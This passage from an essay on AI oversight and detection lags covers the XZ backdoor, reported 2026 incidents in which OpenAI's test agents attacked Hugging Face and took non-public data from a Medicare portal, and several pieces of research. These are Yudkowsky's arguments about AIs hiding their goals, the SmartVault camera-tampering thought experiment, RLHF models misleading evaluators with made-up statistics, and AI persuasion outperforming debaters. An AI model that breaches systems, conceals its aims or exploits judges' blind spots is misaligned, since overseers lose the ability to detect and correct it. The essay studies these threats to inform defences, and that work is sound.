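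The detection lag was therefore about 55 years, although most of the measurable loss came in the last ten. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software flagged them as probable errors, and scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared. The world had time to act because ozone forms again once the chlorine declines. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the Antarctic ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2066. This will not undo the skin cancers that the extra ultraviolet light has caused.

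The measurements detected something nobody had predicted. Molina and Rowland were right about the chlorine, but the models of the time left out reactions on the icy clouds above Antarctica that made the ozone loss there far worse. This supports the reply. But Molina and Rowland gave the first warning by reasoning about chemistry, eleven years before anyone published a report of the loss. If ozone did not form again, measurement alone would have come too late.

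### Half a second at login

XZ Utils is a free set of data-compression tools that most Linux systems include. On 29 March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, reported that recent versions contained a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to get into a computer. The first of those versions had come out on 24 February, so the detection lag was 34 days.

Freund describes in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) how he noticed odd symptoms over several weeks. Remote logins were using a lot of processing power, and a program that checks how software uses memory was reporting errors. A login attempt that normally failed after 0.3 seconds took 0.8 seconds to fail on an affected machine. He investigated the delay and found the backdoor, although by his own account he is not a security researcher.

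This was an effect check, because Freund saw that something had changed before he knew the cause. But it worked by chance, since nobody had chosen login time as a quantity that a backdoor must change, and most people would have ignored a half-second delay. The backdoor could also have done its harm without the delay. Somebody had already tried to remove some of the errors by the time the second affected version came out.

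We know about this backdoor only because it slowed logins and a curious engineer looked into it. We don't know how many other backdoors have had no visible side effect, so this case doesn't show that somebody always notices.

### Eighty-eight days at a Medicare portal

Two incidents from 2026 show how long it can take to trace an AI's actions. On 11 July, AI models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had come from its models.

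Hugging Face could therefore stop the attack on its own servers before it knew the source, as one would expect from the reply, but it could not switch off the models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the models appeared to have been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

After this attack, OpenAI searched its records for other attacks and found an earlier incident in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates, in Australian Eastern time, from documents that the government tabled in parliament. Services Australia runs Medicare, the national health insurance system.

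| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent gets non-public data from a Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |

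For Services Australia, the detection lag was 84 days and the response took four days. Even an instant response would have shortened the total by less than 5%. OpenAI had records of the agent's actions from the start, but it found the evidence only in a review of billions of test and training runs. It then took about four weeks to tell the agency.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the agency rated the incident as low in impact. If the agent had done something irreversible in June, the agency could not have prevented it in September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information (The Straits Times,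 *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI was reviewing tests back to November 2025. Any breach it found from that month would have gone unnoticed for about eleven months.

### An adversary that chooses when to act

A strategic adversary can compare its available acts and choose one for which s + d + r is greater than h. CFCs could not choose to escape notice, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's agent chose the Medicare portal because the agency would be slow to hear about it. The lags that defenders have measured in past incidents are therefore a poor guide to what they should expect from a strategic adversary.

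An AI can also behave well until it is too late for checking to help. In the version of "AGI Ruin" hosted by MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that an AI with goals unlike ours would want to give no sign of them until it could act openly and be almost certain of winning. In item 31, he adds that an AI that understands its situation can behave in ways that deceive people, even about how intelligent it is and whether it understands its situation. He concludes that people can't rely on observed behaviour to learn anything the AI might want to hide.

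Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be trustworthy or to be waiting for an opportunity. If a waiting model never makes a mistake, it behaves like a trustworthy one, and 1,000 days of good behaviour leave the probability that it is waiting at 50%. If a waiting model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving itself away each day, it will get through 1,000 days undetected with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. A clean record then lowers the probability that the model is waiting from 50% to 27%. A longer clean record would lower it further, by an amount that depends on how often a waiting model gives itself away.

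People can use the same strategy. The account that probably planted the XZ backdoor had contributed ordinary improvements since late 2021, and most observers now regard that work as preparation. Anyone who judged the account by its record before February 2024 would have trusted it.

Waiting is also risky for the adversary. Its developers may retrain or replace it, or another AI may act first. The longer a plan's effects take to appear, the more time people have to discover it by accident. If the chance of an accidental discovery is 1% a day, people have a 63% chance of discovering a 100-day plan. These risks may force an AI to act early, while it is still weak enough for people to stop. But the AI may again know the odds better than the defenders do.

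### Trying things on a small scale first

One reply is to introduce a new system in stages. A hospital could install new software on one ward and wait 60 days before installing it on the others. This would limit the damage from any fault the staff noticed in that time, but a fault that took longer to notice would still reach every ward.

Staging helped with XZ Utils. Linux distributions, the organisations that assemble Linux systems for users, usually try new versions of a program in pre-release editions first. Freund noted that few distributions had adopted the affected versions, and most of those had done so only in pre-release editions. He found the backdoor by luck, but it did little damage in its 34 days in circulation, partly because of this routine caution.

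Stages work less well against an AI that can tell which stage it is in. In item 14 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argues that some problems may not appear until the AI could defeat its creators, because only then does it seriously consider doing so. In item 13 he accepts that researchers could try to provoke such problems earlier, in weaker systems, but he thinks this helps only as far as they predict the right problems, produce them, and find solutions that still work on a much more capable system.

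Those conditions are hard to meet if researchers want to solve every problem in advance, but researchers need less if they only want a reason to stop. A developer who catches one weak model deceiving its testers has learned that the training methods can produce deceptive models, and can refuse to build a stronger model with them. Yudkowsky answers, in item 26 on reading an AI's thoughts, that knowing a weaker system is hostile doesn't tell anyone how to build a strong one that isn't, and that a competitor may go ahead anyway. So early stages can give a useful warning, but somebody has to act on it, and a test that finds no problem is weak evidence about an AI that has a reason to behave well.

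Defenders can also make h longer by taking only steps they can undo. The hospital can restore an old copy of its records, for instance, but only if it keeps copies for longer than the detection lag. If it deletes each copy after 30 days and discovers the tampering after 88, every remaining copy will contain the false entries.

Some harms cannot be undone, such as deaths, leaked secrets, and organisms that have escaped into the wild. A series of steps may also become irreversible, even if people could have reversed each one on its own. A hospital that hands over its billing, then its rosters, then its prescriptions to an AI could take back any one of them in the first month, but after five years the staff who knew how to do the work may have left. An adversary could encourage this gradual dependence without setting off an alarm.

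### Earlier signals and a slower pace

A leading indicator is a quantity that changes before the harm does, so it makes s shorter. Genetic material in sewage is a leading indicator of illness. CFCs in the air were a leading indicator of ozone loss, and scientists had measured them there by the early 1970s. But people began to worry about those measurements only after Molina and Rowland explained what CFCs would do to ozone. A defender generally needs to know how the indicator is connected to the harm, and a strongly uncontainable agent may use a connection that the defender doesn't know.

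The defender can partly avoid this problem by watching for things that many different plans require. Yudkowsky expects AIs with very different goals to seek resources and to improve themselves. Unexplained computer use or payments, and new access rights, may therefore be warning signs even when the defender can't guess their purpose. These signs are least useful against a plan that needs few resources or uses resources the AI is already allowed to use.

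Slowing change also gives defenders more time. If a developer releases a more powerful model every three months and takes 88 days to find and repair a fault, the next model will be almost ready before the repair is finished. That model may have the same fault and be able to do more damage. With a year between models, the developer could apply what it had learned to the next model.

A slower pace does not by itself shorten s + d, and it gives a waiting AI longer to prepare. In item 4 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argues that restraint by every powerful developer would only postpone the danger, because weaker developers would eventually have enough computing power to build the same thing. He thinks only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove the time limit. But even a postponement is useful if defenders use the time to develop faster detection, more reliable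 backups and barriers that work without an alarm. For this reason, Esvelt proposes restricting access to the knowledge and materials for making pandemic agents until countries have working systems to detect and contain them.

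## Outcomes judged by people who can be manipulated

Extra time doesn't help if the people who read the evidence reach the wrong conclusion. If a caller persuades the hospital's night staff that nothing is wrong, the staff can still discover the truth later by testing the patients' blood. A mistake is harder to correct when "harmful" just means that somebody judges the outcome harmful, because an adversary can then change the judgement without changing the outcome. But people also misjudge outcomes when nobody is trying to mislead them.

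### Faults that buyers don't notice

Wentworth believes most of the things in his house, such as his keyboard, chair and refrigerator, have faults that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these faults because they don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to correct them. Someone who gets a sore neck after hours at a desk may never connect it with the height of the screen. Wentworth expects the same problem when people delegate research to an AI, because the work could be bad in ways they wouldn't think to check.

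Wentworth's main example, unrelated to Yudkowsky's 10th-century observer, is a portable air conditioner with a single hose. He explains its fault in *Preregistration*, an April 2022 post. The machine draws in air from the room and splits it into two streams, then moves heat from one to the other. It returns the cool stream to the room and blows the hot one out of the window through the hose. This slightly lowers the pressure in the room, so warm outdoor air comes in through gaps in the house. Owners feel the cold air from the machine and give it five stars, but they don't blame it for the warm air. A second hose that supplied the hot stream with outdoor air would largely prevent the problem.

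Christiano doubted that the fault was so serious. Official American efficiency ratings suggested a difference of 20% to 30%, and the product-review site Wirecutter had found little difference when it ran the same machine both ways. Wentworth pointed out that Wirecutter had measured the temperature only within two metres of the machine, and that the official rating gave 80% of its weight to conditions in which the outside air was only 1.6°C warmer than the inside air.

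Christiano estimated the loss with a formula. The exhaust air carries out heat in proportion to T_exhaust − T_inside, and the outdoor air that replaces it brings back heat in proportion to T_outside − T_inside. The machine therefore loses this fraction of its cooling:

(T_outside − T_inside) / (T_exhaust − T_inside)

At 32°C outside, 27°C inside and 54°C at the exhaust, the loss is about a fifth.

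They agreed to compare how much cooler the room was than the air outside. Wentworth was about 90% confident that a second hose would increase this difference by at least 50%, while Christiano expected 33% to 43%. In June Wentworth attached a cardboard hose to his own air conditioner and published *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022). The second hose increased the difference by 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high, less than either man had predicted.

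The measure they had chosen was poor because the room stayed much cooler than the air outside even with the machine off. On its high setting, the machine lowered the room's temperature by 1.4°C with one hose and 2.8°C with two, compared with leaving it off. The exhaust was about 37°C, much cooler than Christiano had assumed, and his formula gives a loss of about 60% with the temperatures from the test. Wentworth concluded that the second hose roughly doubles the machine's performance, but he warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he chose it after seeing the data.

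Some commenters objected that the room had reached a comfortable temperature with one hose, and that shops also sell models with two, so people who buy the cheaper kind may be getting what they want. Wentworth had picked the example because it suited his argument, so it is weak evidence of how common such faults are. But it does show that official tests and professional reviewers can overlook a fault for years.

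Christiano had already replied to the general argument in a 2022 discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a proposal to build AI systems that help with alignment research. He wrote that "recognition is not trivial" is a different claim from "recognition is as hard as generation". A buyer who overlooks the missing hose would have even more trouble designing an air conditioner. Another researcher who agrees with Christiano said he doesn't much care about hidden faults in a refrigerator unless it would be easier to build a better one than to notice them.

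This is a good answer for someone deciding whether to delegate work. It helps a defender less, because even if he can easily check every other property, his safety may depend on one he can't check, such as whether the AI is deceiving him.

### Rewarding what people approve of

The makers of the single-hose machine probably didn't want to hide its fault. But developers who train an AI on people's approval reward it for anything that wins approval, including work with faults that people don't notice.

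Yudkowsky discusses this in two items of the version of "AGI Ruin" on MIRI's website. In item 18 he argues that a reward from human operators is not a reliable sign that an action was good, because an AI can also get a high reward by deceiving the operators, corrupting them, or replacing them with something else that sends the reward.

In item 20, Yudkowsky says that even raters whom nobody has tampered with make systematic errors, regular enough for an AI to predict. Suppose raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. An AI that learns exactly what they reward will learn to sound confident when it is wrong. More ratings of the same kind won't correct this, because they contain the same error. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI that perfectly learned and maximised these rewards would kill the people who assign them. Raters certainly make systematic errors, but those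 errors would be fatal only if the AI also had the power to act on them in the world.

An AI that can predict a judge's errors can also search for plans that exploit them. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 2% of harmful plans. If harmful plans reach him at random, he stops 98% of them. But if the AI can privately test 200 harmful plans against an accurate model of the judge, the chance of finding at least one he would approve is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, and the AI can then submit only that plan.

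In the discussion of alignment research, one participant used guessed numbers to illustrate the problem. Of the possible 10,000-bit proposals, perhaps 2²⁰⁰ would look promising to a human reviewer, and only 2¹⁰⁰ of those would be correct. A promising proposal picked at random would then have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct, and choosing the ones that look best wouldn't improve the odds.

Christiano objected that this kind of count applies equally to proposals by people, yet people do write good ones, because they don't pick them at random from everything that looks convincing. He accepted that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short. In a long review, with well-informed critics pointing out holes, he expected good work to become easier than fooling the reviewer, at a rapid rate that would depend on the kind of work. Wentworth answered that a human author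 can examine the thinking behind his own proposal, and that an AI could more easily fake reasoning that people can follow. So a reviewer may need to know how the AI arrived at its answer, and may be unable to check this.

### The diamond and the camera

The same problem can arise even when the harm is a plain physical fact. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, illustrates this with a thought experiment called the SmartVault. An AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating many locks, motors and other devices in sequences too complicated for people to follow. The owners watch through a camera and reward the AI when the diamond still appears to be there.

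The AI can satisfy the owners by keeping thieves out, or by letting a thief take the diamond as long as something that looks the same stays in front of the camera. The owners would see the same pictures and give the same reward in both cases, although after a theft the AI's internal model of the vault might clearly represent the diamond as gone.

The owners could train a second program, a reporter, to read that internal model and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train it on cases in which they were sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly on all of those cases:

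- **A direct translator** answers from what the AI's model represents about the diamond.
- **A human simulator** predicts what a person watching the camera would believe, and gives that as the answer.

They disagree only when the camera misleads people, and the owners can't train on those cases because they would label them wrongly. So the owners can't tell from the training whether they have the reporter they want.

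Adding other kinds of sensor, such as scales or a laser, would make the deception harder. But a strong enough AI might satisfy or tamper with all the sensors at once, perhaps by a method its owners wouldn't recognise. This problem is harder than the one with webcams in item 19, because the owners can't be sure of getting the answer even though the AI has it.

This argument is about the worst case. The direct translator might be the simpler program, and so the one that training usually finds, but Christiano and his co-authors wanted a method that doesn't rely on such luck.

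### Models that learned to convince their raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes errors harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to imitate people's ratings, then train the language model to get high scores from it.

The experiment used two small models with about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. For the questions, the team tried two rewards, one based on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. For the programs, the team rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study found that people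 typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own.

The researchers, who already knew which outputs were right, then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 engineering and computing students to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before → after | Wrong outputs they accepted before → after |
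|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, while its correctness barely changed. With the specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They were making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

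The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and backed them with made-up statistics that looked authoritative. Their programs became harder to read and passed the tests that evaluators wrote, even when they failed many others. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead. When the team trained models on correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

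Wen and colleagues also tried a detector for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the models in their study.

The evaluators had only minutes and no AI assistance, so the results fit Christiano's view of short reviews but don't test his view of long ones. The models are now several generations old, but later events suggest that the problem isn't limited to small models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. Its trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

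### AI against champion debaters

Wen's models learned to mislead as a side effect of training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models persuade when asked to. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

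In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the proposals and researched them in advance. Forty-three of them later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

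| Human persuaders | Change compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

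The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, the average number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims closely tracked persuasiveness across groups. Accuracy mattered much less, and Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

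The effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, 5 to 10 months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months.

The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters in which they had little at stake. A guard who knows the AI is trying to get past him might be more resistant, and people might trust a friend or colleague more than any AI. Changing someone's view of a policy isn't necessarily manipulation, since some participants may have heard good arguments for the first time. But these AIs weren't strongly uncontainable, and they still beat people who had trained for years. A superintelligence might also exploit weaknesses of the human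 mind that nobody has discovered. Yudkowsky's examples of known weaknesses include optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis.

### Replacing the judge with an instrument

If people are easy to mislead, defenders can rely on them less. A hospital can test blood, a bank can count money, and a programmer can run a much larger set of tests than an evaluator could write in ten minutes. The experiment by Wen's team supports this reply, because the comparison models trained on true correctness became more accurate and less misleading. *Can we safely automate alignment research* similarly argues that people have a decent record of judging scientific work in physics, biology and computer science, and a worse record in philosophy and futurism.

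People still have to decide what to measure and what the result means. Wentworth and Christiano agreed in advance on thermometers and a measure, but the measure mostly failed to capture what they wanted to know, even though nobody was trying to mislead them. An AI helping design a test could recommend one it expects to pass and offer a plausible excuse for any unfavorable result. Defenders can reduce this risk by choosing the test and their response beforehand, without the AI's help. They then lose some freedom to correct a bad test in the way Wentworth did when he changed his analysis.

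### Asking several judges

Suppose three judges each wrongly approve 2% of harmful plans, their errors are independent, and a plan needs all three approvals. Only 8 harmful plans in a million would pass, so the AI would have to search through about 125,000 on average to find one. If each judge also wrongly rejects 10% of good plans, about 27% of them would not pass, which may be acceptable when the decisions are dangerous.

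A majority vote among evaluators helps only if each is right more often than wrong, and otherwise it can make errors more common. Before training, the evaluators of one model accepted 41% of its wrong answers. If three of them made independent errors and decided by majority, they would accept about 37%. After training, each evaluator accepted 65%, and a majority of three would accept about 72%.

Human errors also aren't independent, so a panel of very different people may still share the weakness that an AI exploits. Training raised the error rate of 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task. Hackenburg's team found that the AI had a statistically significant advantage over human persuaders in 45 of 49 groups of participants, which differed in age, politics, personality and other ways.

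Keeping the judges apart helps against simpler manipulation. An AI that can talk to only one judge can't use that judge's opinion to influence the others, and someone who never talks to the AI can judge from records alone.

### An assistant on the judge's side

Buterin proposes giving people AI assistants that run on their own devices and work for them. A person facing a very persuasive AI would then have a somewhat weaker one to help analyse the arguments. This could work even if the assistant couldn't have invented those arguments, because it only has to find the flaws in them.

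An assistant could be particularly useful against the method that worked in the persuasion experiments. Nobody can check 37 claims during a 14-minute conversation, but Hackenburg's team used a program to extract the claims and check them against the web afterwards. An assistant could do this during the conversation and remove claims that are false or don't bear on the decision. Telling people they are talking to an AI would probably help less, since labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive.

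The debate experiments with human judges suggest that such help may improve people's accuracy only modestly. An assistant can also mislead its user, and a user who can't judge the AI's argument may also be unable to judge whether the assistant's criticism is right or whether the assistant is working for him. If millions of people rely on assistants from the same company, one flaw could affect all of them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

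An assistant also may not recognise a technique that relies on facts about human psychology unknown to both it and its user. Defenders don't need to know those facts to limit contact with the AI. They could restrict it to a few short messages a day, which would prevent the rapid stream of claims that gave it its advantage. They could also wait before acting on its recommendations, although they can't infer from the decay of persuasion over several months whether a week is long enough. These limits reduce the danger but don't remove it, because the coached debaters still changed opinions by almost ten points at human speed.

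### Questions that no instrument can settle

In the SmartVault, the diamond is either there or not, whatever anyone believes. Someone who inspects the vault properly instead of relying on the camera can find out. Other outcomes depend partly on what people believe or accept, so no such inspection could settle them.

Political legitimacy is one such outcome. On many accounts, a government is legitimate only if the people it governs have freely accepted it or the procedure that chose it. An accurate ballot count doesn't show whether the voters chose freely. If a referendum would have split 51 to 49, an AI that changes the minds of slightly more than 1% of voters can reverse the result without altering any ballots, and an effect check on the count would find no error.

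Suppose a policy saves 100 lives a year but puts 10,000 people out of work. Economists and doctors can estimate both numbers, but no measurement can show voters how much weight to give each when judging whether the policy is good. An AI could persuade them to care less about jobs without falsifying any measurement. The voters might say they had learned something, while their opponents might call it manipulation, even if both sides agreed on all the facts.

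Consent has the same problem. A patient's signature shows that he agreed to an operation, but not that he understood it or that nobody misled him. So the rules for obtaining consent require doctors to explain the risks, answer questions, and let the patient refuse.

Defenders can do something similar in politics by checking the process. They can find out how many of a campaign's factual claims were false, whether voters knew who was paying for it, whether they heard the other side, and whether the next election can reverse the decision. These checks would catch many kinds of manipulation. But people still have to decide which influences are acceptable, and an AI that can influence voters might influence that decision too. Premise 1 of the reply fails here along with premise 5, because defenders can't state the outcome they want to prevent without relying on human judgement, which the AI may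 already have changed.
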